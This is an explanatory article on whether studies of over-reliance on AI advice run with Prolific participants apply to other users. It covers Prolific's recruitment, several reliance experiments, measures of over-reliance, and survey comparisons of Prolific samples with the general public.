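# Do findings on over-reliance from Prolific participants apply to other users of AI?

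## How Prolific studies of AI assistance work, and why their reach is doubted

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output that is wrong. A student who copies a chatbot's false date into an essay over-relies on it. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting output that is correct. Both errors have become common since people began to make general use of large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models' wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones.

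Researchers mostly measure over-reliance with online experiments. Participants answer questions with the help of AI advice, some of which the researchers know to be wrong, and the researchers count how often people follow the wrong advice. Many participants come from Prolific, an online platform where researchers recruit and pay people to take part in studies. The conclusions usually concern a wider or different group, called the target population, such as all adult chatbot users or hospital doctors. External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Even the researchers who run the Prolific studies disagree about how much external validity their findings have.

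### How Prolific finds participants

People volunteer for Prolific, but it does not accept everyone. According to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, a set of documents for journal reviewers, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7% get in. Prolific compares a live video selfie from each applicant with an official identity document, and screens for rushed answers, low effort and misuse of AI. The screening may remove some of the people most inclined to rely on a chatbot, but it does not remove all of them. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third admitted to using language models in some of their survey work.

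New members fill in questionnaires about themselves, and researchers use the answers as filters. Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 300 of them. A study without filters is open to the whole pool. An algorithm spreads access among members. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* explains that places then go to whoever takes them first, so the company cannot guarantee who the participants will be. Members who have just completed many studies may receive fewer invitations for a while, according to Prolific's *Study Distribution Explained*. Even so, 40% of users in the survey of 800 had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours.

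Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least $8 or £6 an hour. Researchers review each submission, then approve and pay for it, reject it, or ask the participant to withdraw it. Approvals and rejections affect a participant's quality score, and Prolific removes participants with too many rejections from the pool. Researchers can also restrict a study to people with a high approval rating and a minimum number of completed studies. Requiring 95% approval probably excludes few people, since researchers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025, but requiring 100 completed studies excludes all newcomers.

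Journal reviewers sometimes object that Prolific participants are professional survey-takers. In a companion document in its *Methodological Justification Pack*, Prolific replies that experienced participants tend to produce better data. It cites a working-memory study in which approval ratings predicted data quality, while age, gender, nationality and education did not. This is reassuring for researchers worried about careless answers, but less so for those who want to know how often the public accepts a chatbot's mistakes, because participants with a record of careful work may catch more mistakes than the public would.

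Researchers can order a "representative sample" of the United Kingdom or the United States. In the standard version, Prolific matches participants to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity; other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region. Five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 subgroups. Prolific says it gives each subgroup one place and shares out the rest in proportion to the population, with a minimum of 300 participants. Within each subgroup, places again go largely to whoever comes first. If some are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher may drop the age requirement for them.

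This is quota sampling, in which participants select themselves. Nobody knows the chance that a particular woman of 60 has joined Prolific, passed its checks and opened the site while the study was recruiting. In a probability sample, the researcher draws at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Refusals complicate matters, but the known chances let a statistician work out how far the sample is likely to differ from the population on any trait, including traits nobody recorded.

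A quota sample therefore gives the right average only if, within each subgroup, the people who take part behave on average like those who do not, and quotas cannot guarantee this. For example, women over 55 on Prolific would have to accept wrong answers as often as women over 55 who do not use it. Prolific's *What is my target population* recommends representative samples to improve external validity, and they do help where the behaviour under study varies with age, sex or ethnicity. The company also concedes that everyone in these samples is a Prolific user, and that it has not yet added quotas for education and socio-economic status. There are also no quotas for knowledge of a subject, experience with chatbots or trust in machines.

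### One experiment in full

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which features of a chatbot's reply make people accept it. They pre-registered the experiment, recording their design and analysis plan before collecting data. In August 2024 they recruited 320 adults in the United States through Prolific, all with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of 95% or more. Prolific does not currently let researchers combine such filters with a representative sample. The team excluded 12 people, mostly for failing an attention check, which left 308. Each received $3.75 for a session with a median length of 15.3 minutes, about $14.70 an hour.

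Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one prepared reply per question from an AI called "Theta". The instructions described Theta as a prototype built on technology similar to ChatGPT's and warned that it could be wrong. Participants could open any links in a reply but had agreed not to search the web. They did not learn after each question whether they had answered correctly.

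The questions were hard on purpose. The team wrote 32 of them from two children's books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people without any help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (About half do.)

Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order and on randomly assigned questions, so Theta was right half the time. Kim and colleagues measured reliance mainly by agreement, meaning whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's. They counted agreement with a wrong answer as over-reliance. They also recorded accuracy, confidence, time taken, clicks on sources, ratings of each reply, and whether the participant wanted to ask a follow-up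 question.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten, and this contrast was statistically significant (p = .002).

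The level of over-reliance, such as the 78.2% agreement with bare wrong answers, needs to be considered separately from the effect on it of changing the interface or advice, such as the ten-point drop when Theta gave sources. The level in this experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use. Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to having chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's errors look plausible.

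The experiment also produced a result on inconsistencies, which are statements within one reply that cannot all be true. In the Brazil question, Theta's wrong reply was "yes", followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it did not. This is weaker evidence than the result on sources because the team did not plant the contradictions. They occurred in three of the 12 wrong explanations, so the result compares three particular questions with nine others.

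The average effect of sources doesn't show how much individuals differed in using them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Even so, sources would probably help more in a population that habitually checks them than in one where hardly anyone does.

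How often people check seems to vary a great deal between studies. Before the Prolific experiment, the same team recruited 16 people through social media and mailing lists and watched them think aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call. Those participants clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the experiment. Kim and colleagues point out that thinking aloud can change behaviour. But the recruitment and the task also differed, so we can't tell from the two figures alone what caused the difference.

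The limitations Kim and colleagues describe mainly concern the study's tasks. They say their findings may not hold for writing or idea generation, for longer conversations, or for a system that is right more than half the time. They add that people with enough prior knowledge might engage more deeply with the replies. They do not discuss recruitment through Prolific among these limitations.

Yet they had collected some of the relevant data. In a closing questionnaire, participants rated on five-point scales how familiar they were with language models (3.02 on average), how often they used them (3.04) and how they felt about them (3.70). The main statistical models left these answers out and contained the three features of Theta's reply and a separate baseline for each participant and for each question. The participant baselines allow for some people agreeing with Theta more than others do,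 but they cannot show whether regular chatbot users respond differently to sources, or what would happen in a population with fewer regular users.

### The argument from differences in traits

Three traits matter most for the doubt about Prolific. Topic knowledge is what a person knows about the subject of the question before seeing the AI's answer. Familiarity with language models is a loose term for prior exposure to them, which may include having heard of them, using them often, understanding how they work, or having seen them fail. Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach their goal. It differs from reliance, since someone may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because they have no better one. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) base their experiment on this distinction between trust, which people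 form toward a system as a whole, and reliance, which they decide on one task at a time.

With these notions the doubt becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Prolific participants differ from the target population in some trait, such as familiarity with language models.
2. That trait changes over-reliance.
3. The researchers neither measured the trait nor corrected for it.

Therefore the result may not hold for the target population.

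All three premises have to be true of the same trait. If Prolific users spend more time online than other people, but time online does not affect whether they accept wrong answers, that difference does not stop the findings from applying to others. Random assignment does not make participants more like other people. Kim and colleagues shuffled questions and reply types, which established only that the sources caused the drop in agreement among their 308 participants.

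A trait such as familiarity with chatbots can change the level of over-reliance, or it can change how much a feature such as cited sources reduces it. In the second case, researchers call the trait a moderator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced chatbot users accept 60% of wrong answers without sources and 50% with them, while inexperienced users accept 80% and 70%. A sample made up mostly of experienced users will then understate the public's over-reliance but correctly estimate the ten-point benefit of sources. If inexperienced users instead never open a link and accept 80% either way, familiarity is a moderator, and the sample will also overstate the benefit.

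Kim and colleagues measured familiarity and a general attitude close to trust, so an analyst with their data could still check whether either one matters. They dealt with topic knowledge by choosing questions that few people could answer. This choice suits a conclusion about people who ask a chatbot things they do not know, but it does not show how people who know the subject would behave.

### Opposite conclusions from the same doubt

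Nothing in the argument fixes the direction of the error, and recent papers have guessed it both ways.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain answer questions about short news and history videos. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the third. When these participants answered third-round questions without watching the relevant part of the video, only about 20% of their answers were correct, roughly 30 percentage points below comparable answers from people with no assistant. In their limitations section, Møller and colleagues reason that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, are familiar with technology and so may be more likely than the general population to adopt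 AI and rely on it to finish tasks. If so, the experiment overstates the public's over-reliance.

In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 Prolific participants searched the web to answer a medical question, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. With ordinary search results, 65.9% reached the right answer. With a deliberately incorrect AI summary above the results, 43.2% did. Bink and colleagues suppose that Prolific users may be more technologically literate than the general population, in which case the experiment would, if anything, understate the problem. They conclude that if even these people struggled to judge online information, tools that support digital literacy are broadly needed.

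Both teams share a belief about who is on Prolific but disagree about the effect of technological skill. Møller and colleagues have to assume that familiarity makes people readier to hand a task over to AI and also to accept more of its errors. Their closing survey covered familiarity with AI and trust in it, but their main regression adjusted for age, gender, education and politics, so it does not test this assumption. Bink and colleagues have to assume that technological literacy protects people, or at least does no harm, so that less technologically literate people would do as badly as Prolific participants or worse. That assumption would be wrong if less literate people tended to avoid AI answers, or distrusted them enough to look elsewhere.

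Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern to Bink and colleagues, and offer some data to support it. They surveyed 500 Prolific participants about using chatbots for health information, and warn that the pool can be younger and more educated than the American population, which leaves out groups with lower digital or health literacy who may be most at risk. Among participants who saw only a generic disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. But the knowledge test had only two questions, and the study measured trust, not whether participants accepted wrong answers. Applying the result to over-reliance therefore requires assuming that people who trust chatbots more also accept more of their wrong answers.

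Both guesses can also be partly right, because the experiments measured different behaviour. Participants in the experiment by Møller and colleagues decided for themselves whether to consult the assistant, whereas Bink and colleagues placed the AI summary at the top of the results page. Familiarity might make people consult AI more often but believe it less often when they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experienced users consult a chatbot on 80% of questions and accept 50% of its errors, while inexperienced users consult it on 40% and accept 90%. If the chatbot errs equally often for both groups, experienced users accept a wrong answer on 40% of the questions where it would err, and inexperienced users on 36%. An experiment that showed everyone the same AI answer would make the inexperienced group look far more vulnerable, while one that counted only how often people consulted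 the chatbot would make the experienced group look more vulnerable.

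## How over-reliance is measured, and why the figure depends on who is asked

Even when every participant sees the same wrong answer from the AI, researchers can measure over-reliance in several ways. Some of these measures depend heavily on what share of participants already knew the right answer. That share can differ between a Prolific sample and its target population, so the over-reliance figures can differ too, even if both groups respond to advice the same way.

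### What researchers count

The simplest measure, used by Kim and colleagues, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants agreed with. It requires only one answer per question, given with the advice on the screen. But people can agree with a wrong answer without relying on it. Someone who already believed that Brazil holds more than two thirds of South America's population would have answered "yes" with or without the AI.

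This kind of overlap can be large. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people diagnosed skin lesions, spotted deepfakes or made similar judgements. When the AI was wrong and one person working without it was right, a second person working without it gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. People and AI systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

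To separate agreement from influence, researchers can ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and let participants revise. Over-reliance then means switching from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. This measure excludes cases where the first answer already matched the advice because, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, given that the AI disagrees with the person's own answer.

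Studies also measure under-reliance in two ways. If people see the advice before answering, it is the share of correct advice that they reject. If they answer first, it is the share of their wrong first answers that they keep after seeing correct advice.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. On a two-option question, anyone who does this gives the right final answer, so without a first answer appropriate reliance is the same thing as accuracy. With a first answer, researchers often report two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out exactly which cases enter each ratio:

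- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.

Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives the share of correct first answers that people abandoned.

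For numerical estimates, researchers also use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure: (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If a person guesses 100 kilometres, gets 200 from the AI and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.3.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. In 18 of them, participants always answered alone before seeing the advice. In two, they always saw the advice from the start, and the other two used both procedures. These proportions probably overstate how often studies in the field collect a first answer, because the review left out papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Researchers who collect a first answer do not always use it. Ten of the 22 papers count every acceptance of wrong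 advice as over-reliance, including acceptance by people who were wrong from the start. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowdworkers, and about half acknowledge this as a limitation.

In ordinary chatbot use, there is often no first answer to record. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people go back and forth with a chatbot, that its replies can be partly right, and that many requests have no agreed correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final text, and whether the user checked it. Measures of agreement and switching suit a narrower set of cases, where a person makes one decision and the researcher knows the right answer, as in most experiments on over-reliance.

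### How prior knowledge changes the figure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tourists and 100 residents of a city say whether its main museum opens on Mondays. It does not, but an AI says it does. Before seeing the AI's answer, 40 tourists and 80 residents are right. In both groups, 30% of those who were right then switch to the AI's answer.

Twelve tourists switch to the AI's wrong answer. Another 60 were already wrong, so 72 of the 100 end up agreeing with the AI. Among the residents, 24 switch and 20 were already wrong, so 44 end up agreeing with it. The tourists appear far more over-reliant, although 30% of those who were initially right switched in both groups.

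In general, let p be the share of people who are right at first, and s the share of those people who switch to the AI's wrong answer. For a two-option question:

final agreement with the wrong answer = (1 − p) + p × s

The first term covers people who were wrong before they saw the AI's answer. On a two-option question, they must have chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, and the formula assumes that they keep it. The second term covers people who were right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer. With s = 0.3, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.12 = 72% when p = 0.4, and 0.2 + 0.24 = 44% when p = 0.8.

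The relevant p is the share of people who correctly answer the questions the AI gets wrong. Participants' accuracy over a whole test can be a poor substitute, because people and AI systems often get the same questions wrong.

A different denominator can reverse the comparison. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, divided by the number of times their first answer differed from the AI's advice. That total includes times when the AI was right and the person was wrong. Suppose the tourists and residents answer many such questions, the AI is right on half of them, and each group's first answers are as accurate when the AI is right as when it is wrong. By this measure, the residents would look twice as over-reliant as the tourists.

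| Measure of over-reliance | Tourists (p = 0.4) | Residents (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with wrong advice | 72% | 44% |
| Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice (s) | 30% | 30% |
| Right first answers abandoned, as a share of all initial disagreements | 12% | 24% |

Under-reliance depends on prior knowledge in the same way. When the AI is right, only people who were wrong at first can reject its answer. If 30% of those people in each group switch to the correct answer, 42% of the tourists reject correct advice, against 14% of the residents. If a study doesn't record first answers, the residents therefore seem better at handling both good and bad advice, although they differ from the tourists only in what they knew beforehand.

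Researchers who did not record first answers can still estimate s if a comparable group answered without the AI. They can use the share of that group who were right as p, and calculate s as 1 − (share right with wrong advice ÷ p). In the medical search experiment by Bink and colleagues, p was 65.9%, and 43.2% were right with the incorrect AI summary. If the summary moved nobody from a wrong answer to the right one, it kept about 34% of the people who would otherwise have been right from answering correctly. That figure describes the summary's influence better than the 56.8% who finished with a wrong or undecided answer.

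Without such a group, the same level of agreement could reflect very different amounts of influence. Kim and colleagues used deliberately hard questions, so p was probably below 0.5. The 78.2% agreement with bare wrong answers would imply an s of 27% if p were 0.30, but 56% if p were 0.49.

Asking for a first answer only partly removes the influence of prior knowledge, because some right first answers are lucky guesses. Suppose people who know the answer never switch, while people who guessed it switch 60% of the time. In a group where everyone guesses between two options, half are right at first and s is 60%. In a group where 60% know the answer and the rest guess, 80% are right at first, but only a quarter of those guessed, so s is 15%, even though guessers behave the same way in both groups. Researchers can partly separate knowledge from luck by also asking how sure people are of their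 first answers.

Measuring s also takes more data. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was wrong and the person initially disagreed with it in only 13% of cases, so an experiment with a few hundred participants may estimate agreement precisely but s only roughly.

### Level, effect and ranking

Prior knowledge changes the measured size of an effect as well as the level of agreement. Suppose a warning label cuts s from 0.3 to 0.2. Agreement with the wrong answer falls from 72% to 68% among the tourists and from 44% to 36% among the residents. The label reduces switching equally in both groups, but the measured benefit is four points for the tourists and eight for the residents. In general, the change in agreement is p times the change in s, because a warning against switching can help only people who started with the right answer.

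If Prolific participants know more about a subject than the public does, and both groups respond to advice in the same way, an experiment on Prolific will understate the public's over-reliance and overstate the label's benefit in percentage points. If they know less, it will overstate the over-reliance and understate the benefit. Expressing the benefit as a proportion does not remove the problem, because the label reduces agreement with the wrong answer by about 6% among the tourists and 18% among the residents. Researchers who report p and s separately allow others to recalculate the figure for another population.

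Hard questions also make real effects easier to miss. A researcher would need about three and a half times as many answers to detect the four-point drop among tourists as reliably as the eight-point drop among residents. So a null result on questions that hardly anyone can answer is weak evidence that an intervention fails for people who know more.

The ranking of interventions is more likely to apply to other users, because a lower s means less agreement with wrong answers whatever the value of p. If a warning label reduces s more than a confidence score does, it will also reduce that agreement more, among both tourists and residents.

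The ranking can still change when interventions work on different people. Suppose the warning label lowers s from 0.3 to 0.2 for everyone, while links to sources lower it to 0.1 for people who open them and leave it at 0.3 for people who don't. In a sample where 70% open the links, links reduce average s to 0.16, which is more than the label does. In a population where only 30% open them, average s is 0.24 with links, so the label is more effective. The habit of opening links is a moderator, and the researcher needs to know how common it is in both groups.

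### Willingness to follow advice and ability to judge it

A low s can mean that people spot the AI's errors or that they ignore the AI altogether. Distinguishing the two requires checking how often the same people follow its correct advice.

In a study by Von Felten and colleagues, 46 Prolific participants in Britain diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Each participant used two versions of the AI, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose patients so that each version was wrong half the time. Participants kept 75% of their correct first answers when the dengue-heavy version gave wrong advice, compared with 58% for the balanced version, so they over-relied on it less. But they corrected only 12% of their wrong first answers when it gave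 correct advice, compared with 55%. They were less willing to follow the dengue-heavy version and no better at judging when they should, which a measure of over-reliance alone would not show.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions under uncertainty, can measure two aspects of how people use advice separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person wants before following any advice, so a person with a lower criterion follows more advice, both correct and incorrect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends the framework for research on AI assistance because accuracy and agreement figures mix the two aspects together.

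How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. They are right every time if they override only the wrong advice, but just 33.3% of the time if they override only correct advice.

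Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could achieve by choosing case by case between a person's answer and the AI's. They then split people's shortfall from that score into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. They applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but almost all of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Merely making them more sceptical would therefore have improved their scores very little.

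People have some ability to tell when an AI is right. In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. This difference is modest, so an interface could change how willing people are to adopt the AI's answers without changing how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 240 Prolific participants in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a verdict from the AI model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the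 researchers selected listings so that the AI was right on 12 of the 16.

The AI had judged each car three times: from the photographs, from the technical details, and from both together. Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays, which showed either the overall verdict alone or all three verdicts, with or without written explanations. The advice was on the screen from the start, so participants did not give an answer of their own before seeing it.

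| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Overrode the AI when it was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Participants' accuracy was about five points higher with the fullest display than with the plainest, but they were barely better at telling good advice from bad. With the plainest display they followed 67.8% of right verdicts and 56.2% of wrong ones, a gap of 11.6 points. With the fullest they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 0.31 to 0.38, on a scale where following 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice scores 1. The criterion moved much further, from about −0.31 to −0.56, which means participants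 became more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Participants followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often with the fullest display than with the plainest, and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Accuracy rose because the AI was right on three quarters of the listings. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time and participants had followed it at the same rates, the fullest display would have produced fewer right answers than the plainest. The ranking of displays also depends on the measure, since the fullest is best on accuracy and worst on over-reliance.

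The evidence is firmer for correct advice than for wrong advice. Differences between the four displays were statistically significant when the AI was right (p = .0008) but not when it was wrong (p = .218), and each participant saw only four wrong verdicts. When Mishra and colleagues combined the conditions with and without explanations, however, showing all three verdicts significantly reduced how often participants overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040).

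That drop came from listings on which the photograph-based and detail-based verdicts agreed. When participants were shown this agreement, they overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing disagreement had almost no effect. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model.

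*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment that did record first answers. Participants who saw explanations containing examples corrected more of their own errors after good advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. They also abandoned more of their right answers after bad advice than participants without examples.

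Measuring both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) helps test guesses about how Prolific participants differ from the public. If they are simply more sceptical of AI, they should accept fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. If they are better at spotting errors, they should accept fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. Either difference would lead a study to understate the public's over-reliance, but only the first would also lead it to overstate the public's under-reliance. A researcher who reports only over-reliance cannot tell the two apart.

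Mishra and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with judging used-car prices and with AI, and how inclined they were to trust AI. None of the three traits predicted how often people gave the right final answer. But accuracy is a poor outcome for detecting the influence of such traits, because a more trusting person does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, and the two effects partly cancel. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice, people who were more familiar with car prices overrode it more often (p = .025). In their main model, the researchers adjusted for the three traits but didn't test whether any of them changed the effect of the display, so it is unclear whether people with less knowledge of cars, or more trust in AI, would have responded to the extra verdicts in the same way.

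## How Prolific participants differ from the public

The argument's first premise is that Prolific participants differ in some trait from the target population, such as the general public. Surveys show that Prolific participants are much more familiar with AI than the public is, and there are signs that they also trust it more. Topic knowledge is harder to compare because respondents to these surveys reported their experience and opinions but were not tested on what they knew.

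### One questionnaire, two samples

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, regularly surveys Americans about AI, especially sentient AI (AI with feelings). In November and December 2024, it gave the same questionnaire to two groups of US adults. The polling company Ipsos and partner panels supplied 1,099 people, aiming to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Prolific supplied 1,510 through its "representative sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two groups.

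The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, two of the traits for which Prolific sets quotas. It matched less closely on ethnicity, with Hispanic people making up 8% of the sample and 19% of the population. The gaps were wider on traits without quotas. About 51% of the Prolific sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample, and fewer than 1% had not finished high school, compared with 10%. Yet only 6% reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants were also more liberal and less religious.

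They had far more experience with AI:

| Experience | Ipsos and partner panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Talked about AI with a friend or relative | 34% | 59% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Own an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |
| None of the experiences on a list of five | 48% | 16% |

The list of five included the two conversations in the table, reading a book about AI ethics, and seeing someone abuse a robot, directly or on a screen. The two samples had similar mixes of ages and sexes, so differences in age or sex cannot explain gaps this wide.

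The two groups also differed in their opinions. After weighting both samples towards the census, Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 82% of the survey's items. Some of these differences could be small, because with samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question is enough for significance. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

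### How much the measured traits explain

The weights adjusted the Prolific sample only for age, sex and ethnicity, so the remaining differences in opinion might have arisen because Prolific participants were more educated or had more experience with AI. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups' averages comes from measured differences between their members.

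The method first estimates how strongly each trait goes with the answer. Each trait then contributes:

(average of the trait in the Ipsos sample − average in the Prolific sample) × effect of the trait on the answer

The sum of these contributions is the explained part of the gap, and whatever remains is the unexplained part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Ipsos sample scores 10 points higher than the Prolific sample on a scale of worry about AI, and that chatbot users make up 30% of the Ipsos sample and 60% of the Prolific sample. If users score 20 points lower than non-users, the difference in chatbot use explains 0.3 × 20 = 6 of the 10 points. If users instead score 10 points higher, the difference in chatbot use alone would put the Prolific sample 3 points above the Ipsos sample. Chatbot use then contributes −30% of the gap, and 13 points remain unexplained.

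Pauketat and colleagues applied the method to six groups of attitudes. Demographics and experience with AI together explained 4.3% of the gap in moral concern and 7.6% of the gap in caution about artificial sentience. For the other four, the explained part was negative. On how people should treat sentient AI, for example, the Ipsos sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79, a gap of 0.19. Given their measured traits, Prolific participants should have scored higher than Ipsos respondents, so adjusting for those traits would widen the gap to about 0.42.

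Different kinds of experience with AI could also have opposite effects on perceived threat. People who read and watched more about AI tended to see less threat in it, which accounted for 39% of the gap in perceived threat. People with more of the listed experiences tended to see more threat, which contributed −60% to the gap. A single familiarity score that combined both might show almost no relationship with perceived threat.

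Pauketat and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that it would be hard to approximate the Ipsos answers by adjusting the Prolific ones for demographics or by recruiting only Prolific users with little exposure to AI. Traits the study did not measure may account for the unexplained part of the difference between the samples. That part also includes the effects of any trait that influences answers differently in the two samples, and of any difference in how carefully people filled in the questionnaire.

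Careless answers could have distorted either sample. Ipsos respondents, like Prolific participants, volunteered for online panels rather than being selected at random, so a difference between the two samples does not show which is closer to the public. The Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by random sampling, which provides an outside check on experience with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults on that panel said in August 2024 that they had used a chatbot. Pew's question was worded differently from the Sentience Institute's, but 33% is close to the 29% of Ipsos respondents who had conversed with an AI and about half the 64% on Prolific.

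There is no such check for the attitudes, and the survey did not measure reliance. Two people who disagree about whether a sentient machine would deserve respect may be equally likely to accept a false date from a chatbot. The comparison therefore supports the first premise for familiarity, but it does not show whether familiarity changes over-reliance.

### How many Americans use AI in 2026

The Sentience Institute collected its data in late 2024, and AI use has grown quickly since. Surveys of randomly recruited panels are the best sources for more recent figures. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel in February 2026. In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults for the research group Epoch AI. That survey used KnowledgePanel, which recruits from a random sample of addresses and is separate from the volunteer panels that supplied the Sentience Institute's respondents.

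| Panel and date | What people reported | Share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel, February 2026 | Ever use an AI chatbot | 49% |
| American Trends Panel, February 2026 | Use one about once a day or more | 24% |
| KnowledgePanel, March 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| KnowledgePanel, March 2026 | Used one on six or seven days of that week | 8% |

The two surveys took place within weeks of each other in the same country, yet one found three times as many daily users as the other. Pew asked chatbot users how often they use one, so people described a habit. Ipsos asked for the number of days they had used an AI service in the past week. Someone who considers themselves a daily user may still have skipped two days last week.

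The surveys also differed in what they counted as AI. In the Ipsos survey, 47% of those who had used Google's Gemini said they had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary search results. Pew asked about such summaries separately, and 60% of adults said they read them. That means more Americans read AI answers in search results than use a chatbot. The target population of experiments such as the medical search study by Bink and colleagues therefore includes many people who would never open ChatGPT.

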